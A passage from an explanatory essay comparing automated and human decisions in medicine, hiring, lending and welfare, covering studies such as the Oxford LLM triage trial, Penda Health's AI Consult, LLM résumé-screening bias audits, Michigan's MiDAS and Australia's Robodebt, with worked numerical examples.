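Most of these differences favour the model, but written cases can also overstate how well doctors perform in practice. Doctors in a trial have a quiet hour, but may have only a few interrupted minutes in a busy clinic.

### When patients describe their own symptoms

If a model replaced the doctor entirely, patients would have to supply the facts themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this at the University of Oxford with 1,298 British adults. Each participant read a description of symptoms, imagined having them at home, named possible causes, and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

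The researchers randomly assigned people to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they would normally use. Most people in the last group used a search engine or a trusted site such as that of the NHS. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than people using their usual sources.

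The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of the conversations, so roughly 26 percentage points of accuracy were lost before the user had any good suggestion to accept. Users often left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user added more later in only 7 of those. The models also made errors. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

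Accuracy fell by at least another 34 percentage points between the conversation and the user's final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so users chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

People with a model chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as people without one. A model can recognise a disease and still misjudge how urgent it is. The models alone chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases, so even perfect communication between people and models would have left many people with the wrong choice.

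Bean and colleagues collected these data in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. Higher exam scores would not be good evidence that they do, because the models in the study sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of their users answered the matching scenario correctly. Tests in which a model played the patient didn't predict real users' results well either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and did badly on different scenarios.

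### Software that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a company that runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, uses a language model that neither the patient nor the clinician has to consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. As the officer types notes, a program called AI Consult sends them to GPT-4o, which compares them with local guidelines and returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the officer can ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but can still overrule.

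At Penda, the officer makes a judgement before seeing the model's output, and the software then checks that judgement for mistakes. If the software misses an error, the patient gets the care they would have had without it. In bail courts the order is reversed, with the algorithm making a recommendation and a judge checking it for mistakes.

Suppose that officers make an error in a share *e* of visits, the software flags a share *s* of those errors, and officers correct a share *a* of the errors it flags. It also raises false alarms in a share *f* of the sound visits, and officers turn a share *h* of those into new errors. The error rate becomes:

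*e* − *e*·*s*·*a* + (1 − *e*)·*f*·*h*

With *e* = 0.35, *s* = 0.5, *a* = 0.4, and both *f* and *h* at 0.1, errors fall from 35% to about 29% of visits. If officers act on only a tenth of the correct warnings, errors fall only to about 34%, even though the model is just as accurate.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics (39,849 in the abstract, but 39,579 when the two groups are added together). Penda randomly gave the tool to half the officers in each clinic. At first, 35% to 40% of visits with these officers ended with a red warning unresolved, about the same share as among officers who could not see the warnings. Managers then made the tool faster, coached officers and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at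 40% among the others.

To measure errors, 108 doctors (29 from Kenya) read notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. After the coaching began, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Before the coaching, neither reduction was statistically significant.

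The reviewers saw only the notes, which were longer when officers had the tool. Better notes can make the same care look better, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the notes alone. The reviewers also agreed with each other only moderately more often than they would have by chance. OpenAI funded the study, chose the reviewers and took part in the analysis. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. At that rate, officers spend roughly an extra hour for each diagnostic error they avoid, although they also avoid other errors in that time.

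Researchers can avoid relying on notes by having a second clinician examine the same patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) did this at two Nigerian clinics in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*. Doctors on site saw each patient themselves, then assessed the health worker's plans from before and after the model's feedback, without knowing which was which. The researchers also ran laboratory tests for common conditions.

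Software that checks a clinician's draft can still give harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda's clinics in Kenya used an earlier version of the tool that gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. Doctors judged the advice actively harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, the tool removed all the risk in the clinician's first draft. Penda's own staff had found no harmful advice in 99 cases they scored from that version. If the true rate were 7.8%, finding none in 99 cases would be almost impossible by chance, so the two groups of reviewers must have used different standards of harm.

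### Fewer errors but no healthier patients

Korom and colleagues did not find that patients recovered better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered, and their reports may be a poor guide to whether they were treated well. Patients given inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate medicine (12.3%), perhaps because they had received the medicine they wanted.

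A second study at Penda measured health more directly. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial published in 2026, followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the tool, again with GPT-4o. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients treated with the tool and 2.0% of those treated without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

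The tool still seems to have improved the officers' decisions. Reviewers who did not know which group the notes came from rated diagnoses and treatment plans made with the tool as better, according to epocrates, and experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 severe warnings safe and appropriate.

Most of the errors that reviewers count probably do no visible harm within two weeks. In the earlier study, reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool, but in the trial, treatment failed for only about one patient in 50. Many people who visit a clinic get better whatever the clinician prescribes. An unnecessary antibiotic may cause harm much later, or to somebody else. Two weeks is also too short to show the benefit of some of the tool's most valuable corrections. One officer told WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that the tool had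 led her to refer a child with a heart defect whom she would otherwise have sent home.

The trial was also too small to detect a realistic benefit. If 13% fewer treatment errors meant 13% fewer failures, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.74%. A trial would need roughly 43,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and this one had fewer than 5,000. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that a model's effect on outcomes such as death, which matter most to patients, is generally hard to see because so many other things affect those outcomes.

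## Hiring and lending: entrenched human bias

Employers seldom find out whether they were wrong to reject someone, because the applicant goes to work somewhere else and they don't see how well that person does. This is the selective labels problem again, and it hides most hiring errors. Researchers can still detect discrimination without knowing who would have done the job well. They send employers applications from invented people, vary a detail such as the name at random, and compare how often each version gets a reply.

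### Measuring discrimination by employers

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters describe the experiment that Bommasani and colleagues compared with the pymetrics hiring records. They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to the 108 companies. At each company they chose up to 125 entry-level jobs, each in a different county, and sent each job four pairs of applications. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They assigned the applicants' other details at random, so with this many applications the two groups were equally well qualified on average.

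The companies contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, roughly from 25% to 23%. At that rate, a person with a Black name who sends out 50 applications gets about one fewer reply. Earlier experiments mostly found larger proportional gaps, perhaps because very large employers are less biased than the smaller ones in those studies.

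The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, of which about one at most should be a false positive. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so an audit of only the overall average would have missed the discrimination.

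Some of these companies probably used screening software, so the results probably reflect both human and software decisions. However, the gaps varied little between the outside firms that run the companies' hiring websites, which suggests that software does not explain why some companies discriminated more than others. The experiment also covers only the first contact from an employer, not interviews or job offers.

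### How software learns from biased decisions

In the 1980s, a British medical school had far more applicants than places, so it built a program to sort the applicants. The school based the program on admissions files from earlier years, when staff had made the choices. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff had done so (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*).

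Deleting sex and ethnic origin from the files does not reliably prevent this, because other details can stand in for them. Amazon's experimental résumé software, for example, marked down applicants whose résumés contained the word "women", as in "captain of women's crew team". The choice of which outcome to predict can also introduce bias. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If immigrants tend to live further from the office and depend on unreliable buses, software that predicts lateness will rank them lower even if they do better work.

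Yet software trained on biased decisions is sometimes less biased than the people who made them. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) explains this with a model of a recruiter who repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. Type B candidates pass the interview more often, but the recruiter prefers type A. She does not always act on this preference, because her mood, the weather and other irrelevant things also affect her choices. When they lead her to pick a type B candidate, she runs an accidental experiment, and the company's records show how that candidate did.

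Let *q* be the share of choices in which she picks type B, and let *p*ᴬ and *p*ᴮ be the two types' pass rates. Cowgill assumes that the company's engineers know who received a job offer but not who had an interview. On those records, type B candidates succeed at a rate of *q*·*p*ᴮ and type A candidates at a rate of (1 − *q*)·*p*ᴬ. The software picks the type with the higher rate every time, so it makes the better choice only if

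*q* > *p*ᴬ ÷ (*p*ᴬ + *p*ᴮ)

Suppose that type B candidates pass 60% of interviews and type A candidates pass 40%, which puts the threshold at 0.4. If the recruiter picks type B 45% of the time, 49% of her choices pass. Software trained on those choices always picks type B, and 60% of its choices pass. But if she picks type B only 30% of the time, 46% of her choices pass, while the software always picks type A and only 40% of its choices pass. The software does worse than the biased recruiter in this case because it always follows her preference for type A, while she sometimes departed from it on a whim and picked the better type B candidates.

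In this model, the biases that harm an employer most are the easiest to correct. If type B candidates passed 80% of interviews and type A candidates passed 20%, the software would learn to choose type B as long as the recruiter picked type B more than 20% of the time.

The company could avoid some of these failures by recording whom it interviewed. Dividing offers by interviews gives the true pass rates of 60% and 40%, even if the recruiter rarely picks type B. But this does not help if she never picks type B, and it can mislead the company if her choices weren't whims. For example, if she interviews only the most impressive type B candidates, their pass rate is a poor guide to how the rest would do.

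Enough randomness in the recruiter's choices can also compensate for mild prejudice among the interviewers, but not for severe prejudice. If interviewers fail one in six of the type B candidates who deserve to pass, the recorded pass rate for type B falls from 60% to 50% and the threshold rises to about 44%. The software still learns the better choice from a recruiter who picks type B 45% of the time. If interviewers fail half of the deserving type B candidates, the recorded pass rate falls to 30%, below the 40% for type A. The software would then choose type A even if the recruiter had chosen by tossing a coin.

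Engineers usually judge the quality of hiring software by how closely it reproduces past decisions, but a near-perfect match may mean that recruiters were so consistently biased that the software had no fairer decisions to learn from.

### Software that chooses whom to interview

Cowgill also ran an experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers, reported in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020). This is the software-company case that Miller cited. Software scored about 40,000 applicants and flagged roughly 800 whom it gave at least a 10% chance of a job offer. The company automatically interviewed a random half of them and left the rest to its usual recruiters. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

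Recruiters working alone interviewed about half of the flagged applicants. The guarantee added another 30%, whom the recruiters would have rejected, most often for lack of qualifications. These extra candidates passed 37% of their interviews, and 87% of those who received an offer accepted it. They were more likely than the recruiters' usual choices to come from less prestigious colleges, have no work experience, or lack an employee referral.

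The experiment gives good evidence that the recruiters were missing capable people, but it is less clear how far the company should let software replace the recruiters. Cowgill reports that the extra candidates were 14% more likely to pass than those both the recruiters and the software had chosen. However, his results section still has blanks where the detailed comparisons belong, including the comparison with candidates only the recruiters had picked. That comparison is needed to show what the company would lose by dropping the recruiters' choices.

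Cowgill also found that the software's weights did not reliably show which applicants benefited from it. Software that marks applicants down for inexperience can still help them if recruiters mark them down more. Similarly, the penalty in Amazon's software shows that it was biased against women, but not whether women would have fared worse with it than with Amazon's recruiters.

Replacing recruiters with consistent software also ends the accidental experiments, leaving fewer chances to discover that the software is wrong about a group. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a way to experiment deliberately. A standard algorithm picks the applicants with the highest estimated chance of success, while theirs adds a bonus for uncertainty. For example, it would rank an applicant whose chance is 10%, give or take 8 points, above one whose chance is 12%, give or take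 2 points, because the first applicant's chance could be as high as 18%. Interviewing that applicant gives the algorithm more data about people with similar résumés.

They tested both algorithms on past applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large American company:

| Who chose the interviewees | Share who were Black or Hispanic | Share whom the company would hire |
|---|---|---|
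| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms chose candidates who were much more likely to get the job than those the recruiters chose, but they had opposite effects on the share of Black and Hispanic candidates chosen. The exploring algorithm produced 5 fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard one, but chose nearly six times as many Black and Hispanic candidates. It still raised their share above the recruiters' level when Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and sex from it.

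The hiring rates are estimates, because the algorithms were never used to decide whom to interview. Li and colleagues inferred how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done from the results of similar applicants who were. The estimates could be wrong if recruiters rejected people for good reasons that the data omit, but recruiters saw little beyond the résumé. The company also assigned résumés to recruiters at random, and the candidates chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones. If recruiters had been spotting talent that the data don't show, the strict recruiters' choices should have done better.

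A bigger weakness is that "success" here means that the company made an offer and the candidate accepted it. If interviewers are prejudiced, both algorithms learn to favor the candidates they prefer. For a small group of employees with data on job ratings and promotions, the algorithms' scores matched those outcomes better than a model of the recruiters' choices did, which is mildly reassuring.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

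Employers usually let managers ignore hiring software's advice. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for applicants to a simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Half of the workers in these jobs left within about 99 days, after several weeks of paid training, so the companies badly wanted people who would stay.

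Introducing the test lengthened the average hire's stay by about 25%, even though managers could still overrule it and often did. Hoffman and colleagues counted an override whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went without a job. On average, managers made 22% of the overrides open to them.

Managers who overruled the test more often hired workers who left sooner. A manager whose override rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed 6% to 7% less time. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something useful, those who did so more often should have hired better people. The test was also less beneficial at locations with more overrides. By the published estimates, its benefit was about 25% at an average location and about 9% at one with an override rate one standard deviation higher.

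Overrides could still have been worthwhile if the workers they brought in left sooner but worked faster. The researchers found no sign of faster work at the companies that recorded output per hour. They also looked at well-rated applicants whom a manager had passed over for someone rated red but then hired in a later month. These applicants stayed about 12% to 14% longer than the red-rated workers hired ahead of them.

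The study was not an experiment, and its records show hires but not job offers. A manager whose green applicants had all turned her down would therefore appear to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this error is less likely. It may not extend to skilled jobs or teamwork, where an interview could reveal more. These managers also rarely worked with the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

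As in the bail courts, some overrides may have been right despite this average. A ban on overrides would also prevent those, and none of the 15 companies tried one.

### Interviews by a voice program

Software can also conduct the interview and leave the hiring decision to people. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) report an experiment with a recruitment company filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned some 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice program, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters then decided whom to hire based on the interview and a standardised test.

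The program's interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still in the job after 30 days, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted that the program would do worse. The number of people who stayed rose almost as much as the number who started, so the extra recruits were about as likely to last a month as the usual ones. This suggests that recruiters had not simply lowered their standards to make more offers, and that ordinary interviews were leading them to reject suitable people.

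In the Oxford experiment on medical advice, people often left out important symptoms when describing an illness to a language model. In the hiring experiment, the program asked the questions, which may be why it drew out useful information. However, eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the program's interviews and that recruiters needed about twice as long to review them. Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice still picked the program. The published summaries do not cover its effect on the treatment of different ethnic groups, so the experiment is evidence about missed talent rather than prejudice.

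### Automated lending

The effect of automation on racial gaps is clearer in lending. During the pandemic, the US government's Paycheck Protection Program guaranteed loans to small businesses, and private lenders chose which businesses to serve. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that online lenders with automated processes made more than half of the loans to Black-owned businesses but less than a fifth of all loans. Black-owned businesses relied more on automated lenders where racial hostility was greater. When traditional banks automated their procedures, their lending to Black-owned businesses rose.

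Prejudice was only part of the explanation. Automation also made small loans cheap enough to be worth processing and let banks serve customers far from their branches. The government bore the losses, so lenders did not have to predict who would repay. The study therefore shows the effect of automating paperwork and access, but is weak evidence about software that judges credit risk. Fast approval also had a drawback. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, found signs of fraud much more often in loans from online lenders than in loans from traditional banks.

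The results for mortgages are less favourable. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, compared the interest rates of borrowers who posed the same risk to the lender. They could do this because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, take on the default risk on many American mortgages and charge for it by a fixed schedule. If two borrowers are in the same place on that schedule, a difference in their interest rates cannot be a charge for risk.

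Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more for mortgages than other borrowers, and Bartlett and colleagues estimate the total cost at over $450 million a year. The gap was about as large at online lenders as at others for mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but it was smaller at online lenders for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. In an earlier draft, they estimated that the gap was 40% smaller at online lenders overall, a figure that people still quote.

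A lender's software can charge Black and Latino borrowers more even if no employee is prejudiced. This can happen if the software charges more to customers who are unlikely to compare offers, and Black and Latino borrowers have fewer lenders nearby or less time to shop around. Automation removes the loan officer's prejudice, but not the lender's incentive to charge each customer as much as they will accept.

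### Repairing software and repairing people

In a 2019 *New York Times* essay, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan compared two studies of bias he had worked on. The first, in the early 2000s, required sending employers thousands of applications with fictitious résumés, and afterwards nobody knew how to change the recruiters' minds. The second, much later, studied biased medical software. Researchers could examine the software's output directly, find the cause of the bias and correct it.

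American hospitals used the software's scores to offer extra care to patients with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's cost of care as a stand-in for illness, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. The score was fairly accurate at predicting cost, but it understated Black patients' need for care relative to white patients'.

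The difference changed who received help. Black patients made up 17.7% of those whose scores were high enough for automatic referral to the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 46.5% if Black and white patients with the same score had been equally sick. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. This version reduced the measured bias by 84%.

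This repair changed only the outcome the software predicted, and a manufacturer can send such a change to every hospital at once, as Waymo did with its school-bus update. No similar instruction would make thousands of doctors or recruiters change their judgement overnight. Still, Mullainathan's contrast may understate what employers can do about human bias. Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at companies where replies came from a few central phone numbers, which suggests that centralised hiring limits the effect of individual prejudice. This is only a correlation, but a company could centralise its hiring without any software.

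The repair also depended on information that outsiders rarely get: Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the patients' medical records and the details of what the software predicted. A rejected applicant has nothing comparable, and an employer may prefer not to check for bias. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 18 of the 391 employers checked had published audits. Employers decide whether the law covers their software, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

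Even a willing company has to know which bias to look for. The hospital software would have passed checks that it ignored race and that it predicted cost equally well for Black and white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem only because they compared the scores with a separate measure of health. An employer often has no such measure, because its performance records come from the same managers whose judgement is in doubt.

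A fault in widely used software can do more damage than a prejudiced recruiter before anyone fixes it. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, a minority of companies accounted for most of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and those applicants could still hear back from other companies. Applicants whom pymetrics' software rejected for every position could not turn to another of its clients. Hedden and Raghavan dispute, however, that shared software leaves more people without jobs overall. Asking staff to review each recommendation may not catch the fault, since participants in a European experiment on hiring and lending followed discriminatory advice about as often as fair advice.

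### Language models as résumé screeners

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to rate résumés without training it on their own past decisions. This avoids copying the prejudices of one company's recruiters, but the model has learned from text that also contains prejudices. Researchers test for bias much as Kline and colleagues did, by changing the name on a résumé and comparing the results.

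Studies of language models that screen résumés have found different biases. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. These models favoured white names in 85% of the comparisons and women's names in only 11%. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 résumés. The models gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men than to equally qualified white men. The researchers estimate that these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. The racial gap that Kline and colleagues measured is similar in size, but it comes from real employers, while this estimate comes from a simulation.

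Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found the opposite racial bias. The models they tested treated the groups about equally when given simple instructions. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company description and a demand to accept only the best candidates, the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points.

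These studies tested different models on different tasks, so their results do not contradict one another. They show that an employer can learn little from a general audit of a model about how it will perform when its own recruiters use it. A small change in the instructions or a switch to a newer model can create a bias that an earlier test did not find. An employer that combined two models with opposite biases might see no gap on average while treating many individual applicants unfairly, as happened with men and women across the companies in Kline and colleagues' experiment.

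Karvonen and Marks also tried to correct the bias. Telling the models not to discriminate did not work reliably in the realistic setting. It worked better to find the patterns of internal activity that correspond to race and sex and neutralise them while the model was running, which kept the gaps below 2.5 percentage points. This supports Mullainathan's view that software can be repaired, but the method requires access to the model's internal workings, which an employer renting a commercial model does not have.

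*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models tend to prefer résumés they wrote themselves, a bias that a standard audit would miss because it has nothing to do with race or sex. In the paper's simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. Applicants cannot know which model an employer uses, but if most employers use the same one, people who write their own résumés could be at a disadvantage almost everywhere.

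All of these audits measure whether a model treats similar résumés differently. The applicants are invented and never start work, so the audits cannot show whether a model or a recruiter is better at finding good employees. An employer could test that with Cowgill's method. It would interview a random share of the applicants the model favours, whatever the recruiters think of them, without telling the interviewers how each applicant was chosen. It would also have to interview some of the applicants the model rejects, to learn which good applicants the model misses.

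## Welfare and child protection: removing or keeping the caseworker

Public agencies decide who receives benefits, who must repay them, and which families a social worker should visit. Unlike a rejected job applicant, who can often apply elsewhere, a person whom the unemployment office accuses of fraud cannot take her claim to another agency. Some governments have replaced caseworkers with algorithms in these decisions, while others have given caseworkers an algorithm's score and let them decide.

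### Fraud findings without an investigator

From October 2013 to August 2015, the US state of Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to search the records of claimants and employers for signs that claimants had committed unemployment benefit fraud. According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, the system handled most cases without human review. It referred the rest to an investigator, so the state's later review allows a rough comparison of cases handled with and without one.

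The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017), in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, reported on 62,784 fraud findings that the accused had not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that its automated system, MiDAS, had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier check of only some of the cases, described in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

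These percentages are false discovery rates, the share of fraud findings that were wrong. They are not false positive rates, because the review did not count the honest claimants whom MiDAS did not flag. The review also left out fraud that MiDAS missed and findings that staff made before October 2013, so it provides no human benchmark. Investigators probably did not receive a random sample of cases, so the mix of cases may explain part of the gap between 85% and 44%.

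A reversal rate of 44% is very high for decisions that involved a person. The agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the main reason. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings that involved staff, 72% of them because it had averaged the quarterly wages employers reported over every week of the quarter. A waitress who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, including the weeks when she truthfully claimed to have no work.

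Averaging accounted for about 34 reversals per 100 findings, and all other causes for about 13. Most of the errors in these cases therefore came from an agency practice that staff involvement did not correct. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, and the agency then reversed averaged findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. A reversal so made shows that the state lacked evidence of fraud, but does not prove that the claimant was honest.

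In most of the cases that the final review reversed, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. A mismatch between two records can show that someone was overpaid, but not why. The regional newspaper Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin who had to report her weekly pay from a part-time job. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she divided each payment by two. The employer had reported what she actually earned each week, so the figures did not match, and MiDAS classified the discrepancy as fraud.

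According to a law review article by Gilman, most benefit "fraud" in the United States before the pandemic was either honest mistakes under complex rules or theft by others, such as caseworkers. If so, a system that treats mismatches as fraud will usually be wrong even with perfect data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that Michigan's system, MiDAS, also often accused people without all the information it needed because of a fault in importing records.

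### How averaging creates a false debt

Australia used averaging on a larger scale. The government's Robodebt scheme looked for overpayments to welfare recipients going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry. The scheme relied heavily on dividing a person's annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

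Suppose a simplified benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $200. A student has no income for 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full $600 each time. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. Her annual income is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. If she had earned that average while claiming, each payment would have been $400 lower (half of the $800 above the limit). Averaging therefore gives her a debt of 13 × $400, or $5,200, when she owes nothing.

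The calculation has moved wages from fortnights when she received no benefit into fortnights when she did. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. If a man earns nothing one fortnight and $400 the next, his benefit should fall by $100 every second fortnight. His average is $200, so the calculation would find no overpayment even if he had declared no earnings. Both errors come from relying on an annual total, from which neither a clerk nor a better program could recover the fortnightly figures.

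Income averaging works only for people with steady earnings, as Peter Whiteford, who examined it for the inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. It is especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year does not match the tax year. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million.

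A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes reported on Robodebt in July 2023, calling it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Its 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decisions (The Standard, *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*).

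The finding that Robodebt was illegal is separate from its statistical error. The scheme would still have been unlawful if averaging had given the right debt for 95% of people. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. That included the debts of people who had in fact been overpaid. The totals above therefore show how many people the scheme reached, but not how often or by how much its calculations were wrong.

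The same statistical error can do much more harm when the burden of proof falls on the welfare recipient. A debt based only on an average comes with no record of what the person earned in any fortnight. If those records are missing, the student owes nothing when the agency has to prove the debt, but $5,200 when she has to disprove it, perhaps with payslips from several years ago. Michigan's review put the burden back on the state by cancelling averaged findings that employers did not support with weekly figures.

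### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

The Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system, a scandal the city of Amsterdam hoped not to repeat. The city's caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

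In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworkers' first screening. People would still investigate the flagged applications and make the final decision. Smart Check scored applicants on 15 pieces of information, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, but not on sex, nationality or age. Its designers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. For comparison, the city also measured which groups its caseworkers wrongly flagged, which agencies rarely do before they install such a system.

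To judge fairness, the city compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets this measure beside several others for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
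| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data warranted investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When these shares differ, a model that treats both groups equally on one measure will treat them unequally on another. For example, if a model flagged 70% of the people who warranted investigation and 30% of those who did not, in both groups, about 22% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with 33% on Dutch applicants. The city therefore had to judge which harm mattered most when it chose a measure, and it chose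 the burden of needless investigations.

By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women.

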